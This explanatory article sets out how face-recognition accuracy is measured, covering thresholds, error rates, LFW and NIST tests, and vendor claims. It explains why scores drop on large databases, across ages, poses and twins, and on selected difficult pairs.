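# Why face-recognition accuracy falls on new databases and difficult cases

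## How a face-matching algorithm is tested

Face recognition systems automatically recognise people from images of their faces. Phones use face recognition to unlock, border gates use it to compare a traveller with a passport photograph, and police use it to look for a suspect among photographs of known offenders. All of these uses rely on a face-matching algorithm, which calculates how alike two images of faces are. Developers often advertise such an algorithm with a single percentage, its headline accuracy.

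A face-matching algorithm's accuracy depends on which pairs of photographs it is tested on. Suppose its developer tests it on 200 pairs, 175 easy and 25 difficult, and it gets every easy pair right but only 15 of the difficult ones. The developer could correctly report 95 percent accuracy (190 of 200), while another team that tested it on only the difficult pairs could correctly report 60 percent (15 of 25). These figures are for illustration and do not come from a single known study.

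So an accuracy figure depends on the algorithm, the test pairs, and a setting called the threshold. The threshold makes sense only after the steps of matching are explained.

### From two photographs to one answer

Noyes and Hill, in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, break the work into a few steps. The software first finds the face in each image, a step called face detection, and then turns each face into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) described in *FaceNet* uses 128 numbers. They work like map coordinates, but in 128 dimensions, so each photograph becomes a point. Photographs of one person should lie close together and far from photographs of other people.

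The software then compares the two lists and produces a similarity score, which is higher when the algorithm rates the two faces as more alike. Some systems, such as FaceNet, instead calculate a distance, which gives the same information but is lower when the faces are more alike. FaceNet's distances range from 0, for identical faces, to 4.

Face-matching algorithms do not score on a common scale. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, plotted the raw scores of about 200 algorithms on the same 20 pairs of faces. Some algorithms gave scores between 0 and 1, and others gave scores in the tens of thousands. A user therefore cannot interpret a score of 0.6 without knowing which algorithm produced it and what scores that algorithm usually gives.

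In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold and declares a match if the score is at or above it and a mismatch if the score is below. Noyes and Hill describe one common way to choose the threshold, which is to decide what percentage of different-person pairs can be accepted by mistake, then find the score that gives this percentage on a set of images where the true identities are known.

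Deep neural networks changed how software makes the embedding. In earlier systems, programmers chose by hand which image features to compare, such as lines and their positions. By the mid-2000s these systems were accurate on front-facing photographs taken in controlled conditions, but did much worse when pose, lighting or expression varied. A deep network learns its own features from a large collection of photographs with known identities. Its early layers respond to simple features such as lines and dots, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes.

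Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet on between 100 and 200 million images of about 8 million people. The images were grouped in threes, with two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusted the network so that the two photographs of the same person ended up closer together than either was to the third, by at least a set margin. A network trained this way can compare people who were not in its training data, which almost every practical use requires. What it learns still depends on its training photographs, and Noyes and Hill credit the variety of training images for newer systems' ability to handle varied photographs.

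Face matching is used for two tasks. In verification, the system compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. In identification, it compares one image with a stored collection of images of many people. In a trial that Noyes and Hill describe, South Wales Police compared images of suspects with about 45,000 custody photographs and received a list of the 200 most similar. An officer then looked through the list as the operator, the person who reviews the algorithm's output and makes or confirms the decision.

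### The two kinds of error

A system that answers "match" or "mismatch" can be wrong in two ways. It can declare a match between two different people, as when a gate accepts a traveller who carries a stolen passport. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs on which this happens. Or it can declare a mismatch between two images of one person, as when a gate turns away the passport's real owner. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs on which that happens. Each rate has its own denominator, so a test with a great many different-person pairs and few same-person pairs still gives a fair reading of both. (Some sources call them the false accept rate and the false reject rate.)

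To see how the threshold links the two error rates, suppose three same-person pairs score 0.91, 0.74 and 0.52, and three different-person pairs score 0.61, 0.38 and 0.20.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.80 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

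Raising the threshold removes false matches and adds false non-matches. No threshold gets all six pairs right, because one pair of images of different people scored higher (0.61) than one pair of images of the same person (0.52). Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.70 both get 5 out of 6 pairs right, but 0.50 lets an impostor through and 0.70 turns away a legitimate traveller.

Real systems show the same trade-off. Noyes and Hill plot an example in which a false match rate of 10 percent comes with a false non-match rate of 13 percent. Lowering the false match rate to 1 percent raises the false non-match rate to 30 percent, and at 0.1 percent it reaches 53 percent. Frontex, the European border agency, recommends that passport gates have a false match rate of at most 0.1 percent and a false non-match rate of at most 5 percent. This system would therefore be unsuitable for passport gates, even though its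 error rates look tolerable at the 10 percent setting.

Which error matters more depends on the job. A border agency sets a high threshold to avoid accepting impostors, while a detective who wants leads and will check each candidate can use a lower one.

Identification produces many more false matches. A passport gate makes one comparison for each traveller, while a search through 45,000 custody photographs makes 45,000. If each comparison of two different people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false match, about 45 wrong people in that search would score above the threshold.

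### How a benchmark produces a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of images with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare algorithms on the same task. The best-known face benchmark is Labeled Faces in the Wild, which a group at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, released in 2007. Most earlier databases held photographs that researchers had taken under controlled conditions. For *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues wanted photographs that had not been taken for face recognition, so they started from a collection of images from news articles on the web.

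The database's creators ran a standard face detector over the images, threw out false detections by hand, used the captions to help name each person, and removed duplicates. That left 13,233 images of 5,749 people, of whom 1,680 appear in two or more images. The database has few side views because the detector seldom picks up a face from the side, and few images in very poor light because news photographs rarely show people in such conditions.

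The test consists of 6,000 pairs of images, half showing the same person and half showing different people. To make a same-person pair, the researchers picked at random someone with at least two images, then picked two of that person's images at random. To make a different-person pair, they picked two people at random and one image of each. Two people picked at random seldom look alike, so most of the different-person pairs are easy to tell apart.

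Accuracy is the share of pairs that the algorithm judges correctly. Because the two kinds of pair are equally common, random guessing would score about 50 percent, so a score of 60 percent is only a little better than chance.

Choosing the threshold on the same pairs that produce the final score would overstate the algorithm's accuracy. Huang and colleagues therefore split the pairs into ten groups of 600, with no person in more than one group. The tester uses nine groups to set the threshold and any other parameters, measures accuracy on the tenth, and repeats this until every group has been the test group once. The published figure is the average of the ten accuracies, with a standard error that indicates how much the result varies between groups.

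When Schroff and colleagues followed this procedure, the best distance threshold for FaceNet was 1.242 in nine of the ten rounds and 1.256 in the other. Such stability is expected when all ten groups come from the same pool of news photographs, so it is not evidence that 1.242 would suit photographs from another source.

Scores on this benchmark rose quickly once deep networks arrived. *DeepFace* (Taigman, 2014) reported 97.35 percent with a network trained on four million images, and FaceNet reached 99.63 percent a year later. On the home page for the benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, the curators list seven test pairs that are labeled as the same person but show two different people. They ask researchers to leave these errors in place so that new results stay comparable with old ones. An algorithm that judged every pair correctly would therefore score about 99.9 percent.

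In the FaceNet paper, Schroff and colleagues also tested the same network on a separate set of about one million images. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, it recognised 87.9 percent of same-person pairs, a false non-match rate of about 12 percent. Both the images and the measure differ from those behind the 99.63 percent figure, so the gap cannot be attributed to either alone.

Two scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild are not always comparable, because the algorithms may have been trained on different data. The original rules were written for researchers who trained only on the database's own images, but many soon brought in outside photographs. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014), in an update also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, therefore sorted results into six categories according to the training data. The most permissive category allows any number of outside photographs labeled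 with names, provided that nobody in them also appears in the test.

Rules of this kind cannot fully protect a public benchmark, because anyone can download the test pairs. A developer who tries many versions of an algorithm and publishes the one with the best score has in effect fitted the algorithm to the test, so the published accuracy will be too high. Huang and colleagues agreed that a hidden test set is the best protection but decided against one for practical reasons. Instead, they provided a separate set of pairs for development, hoping that researchers would save the real test for the end.

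### Tests on images that developers have not seen

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, keeps its test images hidden. The US government has sponsored face-recognition competitions since the 1990s. In 2000, NIST began the Face Recognition Vendor Test, an independent check on commercial and prototype systems, to help determine where and how people can best use the technology, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). NIST has since renamed the programme and split it in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers identity matching, and a sister programme covers other kinds of image analysis, such as judging image quality. Both run continuously, and developers may submit a new algorithm to the main tracks as often as every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology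 Evaluations* (2016).

A developer sends NIST finished software, and NIST runs it as a black box on its own images. NIST does not let the software train on or adapt to the test images, because customers almost always use an algorithm without adjusting it to their own photographs.

NIST's test collections are far larger than any public benchmark. For a 2019 evaluation of identification, it used 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people. It added three smaller sets of less controlled images: 3.2 million from webcams, 2.5 million by photojournalists and amateur photographers, and 200,000 side views.

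The size of a test set limits how low a false match rate it can measure. Patrick Grother, the computer scientist who runs NIST's tests, told Route Fifty that a single percentage cannot express an algorithm's accuracy. NIST's reports instead plot the two error rates against each other. To rank verification algorithms in 2020, Grother and colleagues fixed the false match rate and compared the resulting false non-match rates. They set the false match rate at one in a million for visa photographs and one in 100,000 for police mugshots and uncontrolled "wild" photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so the lowest nonzero false match rate it can measure is one in 3,000, which is too high for such a comparison.

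Following NIST's rule, Grother and colleagues gave a low similarity score to every comparison with a photograph that the algorithm could not process, for instance because it found no face. The low score counts as an error if both photographs show the same person, so a developer cannot improve the result by having the software refuse hard images.

The programme keeps a separate result for each kind of image, and an algorithm's rank can change from one kind to the next. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* lists one company's algorithm as 131st in January 2026 for comparing border photographs with kiosk photographs, and 178th for comparing visa photographs with border photographs.

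## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Testers calculate headline accuracy in several ways. For Labeled Faces in the Wild, it is the share of all pairs, same-person and different-person, that the algorithm classifies correctly. For NIST's tests, accuracy often means the share of same-person comparisons that the algorithm correctly matches at a false-match rate fixed by NIST. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* used it this way when it reported that 45 of 105 algorithms were more than 99 percent accurate at searching 1.6 million police mugshots in April 2023. NIST had set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.3 percent of searches for people not in the database returned a match, and those errors do not reduce the 99 percent. In a search, accuracy can also mean how often the right person comes first in the list of candidates, with no threshold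 applied.

When accuracy means the share of pairs judged correctly, the calculation is:

accuracy = 1 − (d × false match rate + (1 − d) × false non-match rate)

Here d is the share of test pairs that show different people, which is one half on Labeled Faces in the Wild. A score of 95 percent on that test could therefore come from systems that a border agency would regard as very different. One might accept 5 percent of impostors and reject 5 percent of rightful passport owners. Another might accept no impostors but reject 10 percent of owners, and a third might reject no owners but accept 10 percent of impostors.

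### The threshold

In the example system that Noyes and Hill plot, changing only the threshold can change accuracy by about 15 percentage points. On a test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, the system would be 88.5 percent accurate at a false match rate of 10 percent, 84.5 percent at 1 percent and about 73.5 percent at 0.1 percent. A developer who wanted the highest score would choose the loosest of these settings, which lets through one impostor in ten, a hundred times the rate Frontex allows at passport gates.

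Real systems also have many possible scores. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all of them police custody photographs. The volunteer was in the collection in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

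With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91 percent. But without a threshold the software returns candidates for everybody, so a search for someone who is not in the collection always produces wrong people. With a threshold, the results were:

| Threshold | Searches that found a person who was in the collection | Searches that returned someone when the person was absent |
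|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

A police force could truthfully quote 99.91, 99.0 or 91.9 percent for the same software and the same photographs, but only the 91.9 percent figure comes from a setting that produced no false matches in the test.

### The share of impostors

Even with the threshold fixed, accuracy changes with the proportion of pairs that show different people. The table below shows the accuracy that the formula gives for Noyes and Hill's example system when that proportion is 1%, 50% and 99%.

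| False match rate / false non-match rate | 1 in 100 pairs shows different people | Half do | 99 in 100 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 13% | 87.0% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| 1% / 30% | 70.3% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| 0.1% / 53% | 47.5% | 73.5% | 99.4% |

At its strictest setting, a system with the same two error rates can be 47.5 or 99.4 percent accurate, depending on the mix of face pairs tested. That setting looks worst when most pairs show the same person and best when most show different people.

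At a passport gate, nearly every pair shows the same person, because nearly every traveller carries their own passport. In Frontex's *ABC Best Practice Technical Guidelines* (2015), the 0.1 percent limit on false matches is a requirement, while the 5 percent limit on false non-matches is only a recommendation. Take a gate that only just meets both, and imagine that 100,000 travellers use it, 10 of them impostors. (The number of impostors is an assumption.)

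The gate wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 99,990 honest travellers, or about 5,000 people. Each of the 10 impostors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, so the gate will almost certainly stop them all. Its accuracy is 95 percent, but only about one in 500 of the roughly 5,009 people it refers to an officer is an impostor.

A gate with no camera that let everybody in would be wrong about only the 10 impostors, so its accuracy would be 99.99 percent. It would score higher than the working gate but do nothing for security.

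A better algorithm does not remove the problem. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) set stricter limits for the Entry/Exit System, which registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU. Face verification must miss fewer than 1 percent of genuine travellers at a false match rate of 0.05 percent. With the same 100,000 travellers, a gate at those limits would refer about 1,010 people, a fifth as many as before, and about one in 100 of them would be an impostor. That is a large improvement for travellers and officers, but the gate's accuracy would be 99.0 percent, still lower than that of the gate with no camera.

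In a search, almost all comparisons are between different people. If a suspect has one photograph in a collection of 45,000, the other 44,999 comparisons show different people. Software that answered "mismatch" every time would be right in 99.998 percent of comparisons but would never find the suspect.

### The size of the collection

If f is the false match rate for one comparison, N is the number of stored faces and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for an absent person returns at least one false match is:

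1 − (1 − f)^N

Even a false match rate of one in 100,000 produces many errors when the database is large. With 1,000 stored faces, about 1 percent of searches for someone not in the database would return a match. With 10,000 faces the share is 9.5 percent, and with 100,000 it is 63 percent. With a million, nearly every such search returns someone, and the average search returns ten wrong people.

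To keep false alarms to 1 percent of searches in a collection of 100,000, the false match rate must be about one in ten million. Meeting NIST's 0.3 percent limit in a collection of 1.6 million would require a rate of about one in 530 million if comparisons were independent. Even a very good accuracy figure for verification therefore cannot be used to predict how well the same algorithm will search a large collection.

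The comparisons are not independent, because some faces resemble many others in a collection and some resemble few. Suppose half of all people have a false match rate of two in 100,000 and the other half never produce a false match. The average is still one in 100,000, but only 43 percent of searches among 100,000 faces would now return a false match, because the false matches are concentrated on fewer people.

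The National Physical Laboratory found that false alarms were concentrated in some groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false alarm rate was 2.7 percent, but it was 0.04 percent for white volunteers and 9.9 percent for Black women. The 63 percent estimate is therefore too high for the average search and too low for a person whose face the algorithm often confuses with others.

Results are worse with larger collections in NIST's tests, although the effect of size is hard to isolate. The Bipartisan Policy Center reported that only three algorithms stayed above 99 percent accuracy when the collection grew from 1.6 million to 3 million mugshots and a person's two photographs were taken at least 12 years apart. Ageing probably explains much of that drop. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, point out that NIST's mugshot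 test goes up to 12 million faces, while some commercial systems search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. They expect accuracy to fall much further at that scale.

The European Commission seems to have been cautious about searching by face alone. Its decision for the Entry/Exit System sets accuracy limits for searches by fingerprint and for searches by fingerprint and face together, but none for searches by face only.

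### Photographs that never receive a score

Some photographs drop out before the algorithm compares them. The software may find no face, a quality check may reject the image, or the tester may have removed poor images in advance. If the published percentage covers only the remaining photographs, it will be higher than the share of all photographs the system got right.

If a system rejects 37 percent of the photographs it receives and gives the right answer for 95 percent of the rest, it gives the right answer for only 60 percent of all the photographs (0.95 × 0.63). In a trial by South Wales Police, the system rejected 60 percent of submitted images over about five months, according to Noyes and Hill.

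Testers can account for rejected photographs by counting each one as a miss, as NIST does. In *Independent Vendor Tests*, Cognitec credits much of the improvement in its recent NIST results to software that finds the face in more images. A score can rise this way even if the matching step has not improved.

The National Physical Laboratory also counted a rejected photograph as a failed search, and only one was rejected in the 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection. However, its photographers had already retaken any smartphone picture that was out of focus or blurred by movement, or in which the volunteer's eyes were closed, and had set the original aside. Staff also marked the position of the eyes by hand in 28 images that had given odd results. Police can do this too, and counting all 28 as misses would only lower the score from 99.91 percent to about 99.1 percent. The retaken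 photographs matter more, because they mean the score is for clear pictures of cooperative people, and the laboratory noted that the images police search with vary in quality.

Cameras can cause most of the errors in a complete system. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security tested systems that photographed volunteers as they walked through in groups of two and four. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the cameras accounted for about 97 percent of the errors and the matching algorithms for about 3 percent. A test that begins with finished photographs would have measured only the algorithms' errors.

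Border agencies have to plan for people whose images can't be used. For fingerprints, Frontex expects that up to 3 percent of travellers will be unable to give a usable print, for instance because of a disability, and it adds this to the 3 percent that the algorithm may wrongly reject. So even if the algorithm stays within its limit, border guards could still have to check nearly 6 percent of travellers. For the Entry/Exit System, the European Commission set a target of zero for registrations that fail because of poor image quality.

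### A vendor's "above 95%"

An advertisement from FaceFirst, an American company that sold face-recognition software to police, shows how these omissions can combine. In 2016 its website promised "an identification rate above 95%", as measured by the US government's Face Recognition Vendor Test, and called the technology "the industry's finest". *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a report on police use of face recognition from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, scrutinized the claim.

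FaceFirst's software used an algorithm from Cognitec. The Center on Privacy & Technology, in the chapter *Accuracy*, traced the 95 percent accuracy figure to a 2006 test, as FaceFirst acknowledged on its own website. The figure was by then ten years old. In a 2015 contract with the San Diego Association of Governments, which ran a face-recognition system for local police, FaceFirst stated that it "makes no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product's face recognition.

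*FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2009), the published results of the 2006 test, reports only verification, at a false match rate of 0.1 percent, and gives no identification rate. Cognitec's algorithm missed about 1.9 percent of same-person pairs in large, evenly lit photographs taken at the University of Notre Dame, and about 5 percent in small, heavily compressed photographs from the US State Department's visa service. The visa result is the closest to "95 percent", though FaceFirst may have had another figure in mind.

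San Diego's police were searching a collection of 1.4 million mugshots, often from mobile devices in the field, not doing verification. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, each search would return about 1,400 wrong people. The police could have used a higher threshold to avoid these false matches, but the algorithm would then have missed more than 5 percent of the people it should have found.

In the 2006 test, the lowest miss rate for same-person pairs was 0.8 percent when both photographs were taken in controlled light and 11 percent when one was taken in uncontrolled light. Phillips and colleagues stated that they had not designed the test to measure systems in operation.

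The 95 percent figure was old, but not necessarily too high. As the Center on Privacy & Technology noted, Cognitec had certainly changed its algorithm since 2006, and the tests had become harder. Cognitec's 2015 product may well have beaten the old algorithm on the old photographs. But a buyer could not tell from the figure how the product would perform on San Diego's photographs.

Some agencies have asked for much more than a single accuracy figure when buying a system, and others have set no accuracy requirement at all. San Francisco's police department wanted an error rate of 1 percent or better, copies of every earlier NIST result for the algorithm, a test on delivery and regular tests afterwards. South Sound 911, an emergency agency in Washington State, asked for a match rate of "a 96% confidence rating" but didn't say how many false matches it would accept. When a company asked Los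 Angeles County what accuracy it expected, the county said it had no expectations and was asking vendors to explain what was possible. Frontex advises agencies not to rely only on the algorithm provider's figures and recommends a test by an independent laboratory or an official agency.

### Ranking algorithms on a common test

Developers and testers have good reason to keep publishing single figures, because these figures make algorithms easy to compare. If every algorithm is tested on the same pairs under the same rules, the mixture of pairs, the size of the collection and the treatment of rejected photographs do not vary, so a difference in score reflects a difference between algorithms. Canmetin and colleagues, who criticize how vendors and police use benchmark scores, agree that benchmarks are valuable for comparing algorithms and tracking progress.

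Comparing accuracy figures shows how much algorithms have improved only if the test stays the same. Between the 2002 and 2006 vendor tests, the best published miss rate fell from 20 percent to about 1 percent, at a false match rate of 0.1 percent both times. But the 20 percent came from the State Department's photographs, and the 1 percent from much sharper ones taken at Notre Dame. Phillips and colleagues also ran the 2006 algorithms on the State Department set, where the best one missed 2.6 percent. The algorithms had therefore improved by a factor of about 7.7, and better photographs accounted for the rest of the twentyfold drop.

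Small gaps between scores may also mean little. Phillips and colleagues divided each set of photographs into many parts and calculated a miss rate for each part. On the Notre Dame photographs, the middle half of the miss rates ran from 0.6 to 1.5 percent for an algorithm from Neven Vision and from 1.0 to 1.7 percent for one from Viisage. These ranges overlap, so the Neven Vision algorithm is not clearly more accurate.

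In 2006, the ranking of algorithms already depended on the kind of photograph. Toshiba's algorithm was the best on the State Department's images, where it missed 2.6 percent of genuine matches and Neven Vision's missed about 5 percent. Toshiba had designed its algorithm for small images such as passport photographs, and it did not do consistently well on the other sets. A visa office that chose its software by the Notre Dame ranking would have bought Neven Vision's and missed about twice as many genuine applicants as it would have with Toshiba's.

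## What makes a pair of faces difficult to match

Even within one collection of photographs, algorithms make far more errors on some pairs than on others. Researchers call the pairs with more errors difficult, but they use the word in three ways.

A pair of faces can be difficult to match because a photograph is blurred, dark or low in resolution, or because a face is turned away or partly covered. The faces themselves can also make a pair difficult. Identical twins look alike, and someone photographed at 20 and again at 50 may look like two people. Researchers also sometimes call a pair difficult because an algorithm gave a low similarity score to two photographs of one person or a high score to photographs of two different people.

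A pair can be difficult in one of these ways and not in the others. NIST slides on image quality include two high-quality photographs that produced a false match because they show sisters. The slides also report that ageing lowers the scores of same-person pairs whatever the image quality. A better camera can prevent blur, but it can't change how closely two people resemble each other.

### Pairs that an older algorithm scored badly

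*Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, 2007) compared people with seven algorithms on the same pairs of faces. The photographs came from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a US competition that began in 2004. One photograph in each pair had the controlled lighting of a passport picture, and the other was taken in a place such as a corridor. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, the median algorithm matched 42 percent of the same-person pairs. When both photographs had controlled lighting, the median entrant in the competition matched 91 percent.

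The collection offered 128 million pairs, too many to show to people, so the researchers chose some using similarity scores from an older algorithm. A same-person pair counted as difficult if its score was more than two standard deviations below the average for same-person pairs, and a different-person pair if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average for different-person pairs. Easy pairs came from the opposite extremes. Every pair showed two white faces of the same sex, so people could not use differences in race or sex to tell the faces apart.

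In the main experiment, 49 students viewed 240 pairs of faces, half easy and half difficult, for two seconds per pair and rated how sure they were that both faces belonged to the same person. Three of the seven algorithms beat the students on the difficult pairs, and six beat them on the easy pairs. More time would probably not have helped the students, because another group with unlimited time did no better.

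The students and all seven algorithms were less accurate on the difficult pairs than on the easy ones. The older algorithm, which was not one of the seven, had selected the pairs, so their difficulty was not specific to that algorithm.

### The Good, the Bad and the Ugly

In *An Introduction to the Good, the Bad, & the Ugly Face Recognition Challenge Problem*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2011) put the same 437 people in each of three sets of pairs, so differences in accuracy between the sets cannot be due to some people being harder to recognise than others.

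The Good, Bad and Ugly sets of face pairs come from 9,307 photographs of 570 people, taken at the University of Notre Dame within one academic year with one model of camera. Everyone faced the camera, in a hallway or outdoors. To score the pairs, the researchers put the scores from three of the best algorithms in the 2006 vendor test on a common scale and combined them. For each person, they put the pairs with high scores in the Good set, those with roughly average scores in the Bad set, and those with low scores in the Ugly set. The two photographs in a same-person pair always came from different days, and each person had the same number of photographs in every set.

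Each set contained 3,297 same-person pairs and about 1.17 million different-person pairs. The table gives the verification rate, the share of same-person pairs matched at a false match rate of 0.1 percent, for the combined algorithm and for a simpler one that the researchers supplied as a starting point for others. The last column converts the combined algorithm's rate into the accuracy the algorithm would have on a test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs.

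| Set | Combined algorithm | Simpler algorithm | Combined algorithm's accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 98% | 64% | 99% |
| Bad | 80% | 24% | 90% |
| Ugly | 15% | 7% | 57% |

The choice of pairs could lower accuracy from 99 to 57 percent with the same people, camera model and system. A looser threshold would raise the 57 percent, because nearly all the errors in the Ugly set are missed matches.

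The researchers sorted the pairs into the Good, Bad and Ugly sets using only same-person scores, so the Ugly set isn't a test of lookalikes. Different-person pairs scored much the same in all three sets. With a single threshold, there were 1,683 false matches in the Good set, 724 in the Bad and 1,133 in the Ugly.

Poor photographs don't explain the Ugly set either. In *When High-Quality Face Images Match Poorly*, Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues (2011) used the full collection of 9,307 photographs to test whether difficulty comes from individual photographs. They labeled 14,517 same-person pairs as easy, 10,868 as hard, and 35,564 as in between. If bad photographs caused the failures, each bad one should be hard to match with every other photograph of the same person, but only 86 photographs were. At an average of 13 pairs per photograph, those 86 could account for only about a tenth of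 the hard pairs.

Beveridge and colleagues found 214 "contrary" photographs, each of which was hard to match with one photograph of the same person but easy to match with another. The other photograph in each hard pair was also easy to match with a different photograph of that person. The two photographs in a hard pair were always taken in different places, while those in an easy pair were almost always taken in the same place. This held even for places that seemed interchangeable, such as two indoor locations with fluorescent lights.

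Aggarwal, Biswas and colleagues (2012) measured characteristics such as sharpness, shadows, colour and facial expression in the same photographs. The difference between the two images in a pair varied significantly across the three sets. A photograph that passes a quality check can therefore still belong to a difficult pair.

*Comparing Face Recognition Algorithms to Humans on Challenging Tasks* (Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues, 2012) compared people with a combination of three algorithms on pairs sorted in this way. The combination was more accurate than people on the good and moderate pairs and about as accurate on the poor ones. Because it was never less accurate, the researchers suggested that face recognition might be ready for uses of similar difficulty.

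### Pairs that algorithms got entirely wrong

A year later, Rice, Phillips and colleagues (2013), in *Unaware Person Recognition From the Body When Face Identification Fails*, searched the database of the 2006 vendor test for pairs of photographs on which the algorithms failed completely. In the pairs they selected, the algorithms gave every same-person pair a lower similarity score than any different-person pair, so a threshold between the two groups of scores would get every pair wrong.

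College students then judged the pairs. They performed above chance when they could see the face and upper body, and just as well when the researchers masked the face. When they saw only the face, their accuracy was essentially random, according to NIST's *Not Just a Pretty Face*. The students had beaten the algorithms by looking at bodies, which the algorithms did not use, but they didn't realize it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Identifying People by Their Bodies When Faces Are No Help* reports that they said they relied on features such as the nose and ears. Eye tracking showed that they looked longer at the body when the face was of little use.

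The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that people can use information outside the face when the face is uninformative. In their 2014 review, *Comparison of Human and Computer Performance Across Face Recognition Experiments*, Phillips and O'Toole concluded more broadly that people outperform algorithms on video and on difficult pairs of still images. All these algorithms predate the deep networks that now dominate face recognition, so neither that conclusion nor the algorithms' victories in 2007 and 2012 describe today's systems.

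### What choosing pairs by their errors builds in

Suppose two algorithms are each right on 900 of 1,000 pairs, and a researcher makes a new test from the 100 pairs that the first algorithm got wrong. The first algorithm scores zero on this test. If the second algorithm's errors are independent of the first's, it scores about 90 percent and looks far better, although the two were equally accurate on the original 1,000. If the second fails on the same 100 pairs, it also scores zero.

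The same effect applies to the pairs that Rice and colleagues chose. A coin toss would get about half of them right, but the algorithms scored zero because the researchers searched for pairs the algorithms got wrong. The combined algorithm's 15 percent on the Ugly set is also partly a result of selection, because the set's creators picked pairs on which the algorithm's scores were low.

The simpler algorithm's results are better evidence because its scores were not used to choose the face pairs. Its verification rate fell ninefold, from 64 percent in the Good set to 7 percent in the Ugly set, while the combined algorithm's fell by a factor of between six and seven. The difficulty therefore carried over to the simpler algorithm.

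A test of selected pairs can't show how often such pairs occur. About 18 percent of the same-person pairs that Beveridge and colleagues examined were hard by their definition, but that share depends on their photographs and the cutoff they chose. A test of selected pairs also doesn't rank people and algorithms fairly if the pairs were chosen based only on the algorithms' errors.

*Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (White, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) used pairs that had been difficult for both algorithms and people. The pairs came from the Bad and Ugly sets, and at least 8 percent of the best-performing students in earlier tests had made a mistake on each one. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Forensic examiners, who compare faces professionally,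 averaged about 0.94 with 30 seconds for each pair, and the algorithm scored 0.687.

The choice of pairs still favours the examiners, because it was based on what algorithms and students had found hard and not on any examiner's errors. Even so, the result is good evidence that a pair an algorithm cannot match may contain enough information for a trained person to match it. Combining the ratings of about eight examiners raised the score to 0.997.

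### Difficult pairs made from good photographs

Later researchers instead chose pairs by visible features, such as age or a beard. They had good reason to want harder tests. In *Cross-Age LFW*, Zheng, Deng and Hu (2017) correctly labeled 86.23 percent of pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild without comparing the faces. Their rule answered "mismatch" if the two people differed in sex or race, or if their estimated ages were more than ten years apart, and "match" otherwise.

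Zheng and colleagues built Cross-Age LFW as a harder version of the LFW benchmark. They asked 300 student volunteers to search the web for photographs of the same people at widely different ages, then used software to estimate the ages and picked the pair with the largest gap for each person. The average age gap in same-person pairs was about 17 years, up from about 5 in LFW. For different-person pairs, the researchers chose two people of the same sex and race at random. The algorithms they tested scored about 10 to 17 percentage points lower than on LFW. A related set, Cross-Pose LFW, uses pairs with large differences in head position.

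In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) added three more sets, each with 3,000 same-person and 3,000 different-person pairs. "Goldilocks" refers to difficulty that is neither too low nor too high.

- **Hadrian** tests facial hair, using police mugshots. Same-person pairs show a man clean-shaven and with a full beard, and different-person pairs show two men with full beards.
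- **Eclipse** tests exposure, also with mugshots. Same-person pairs combine a dark photograph with a bright one, while different-person pairs have two dark or two bright photographs.
- **ND-Twins** uses photographs from a festival for twins in Twinsburg, Ohio. Same-person pairs differ in head position or in whether the photograph was taken indoors, and different-person pairs show the two twins.

Wu and colleagues tested 15 algorithms, one for each combination of five training methods and three collections of training photographs. All 15 used the same type of deep network.

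| Test set | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 99.79% | 99.82% |
| Cross-Age LFW | 96.09% | 96.18% |
| Cross-Pose LFW | 94.04% | 94.98% |
| Hadrian | 92.62% | 95.68% |
| Eclipse | 82.81% | 84.12% |
| ND-Twins | 71.56% | 84.67% |

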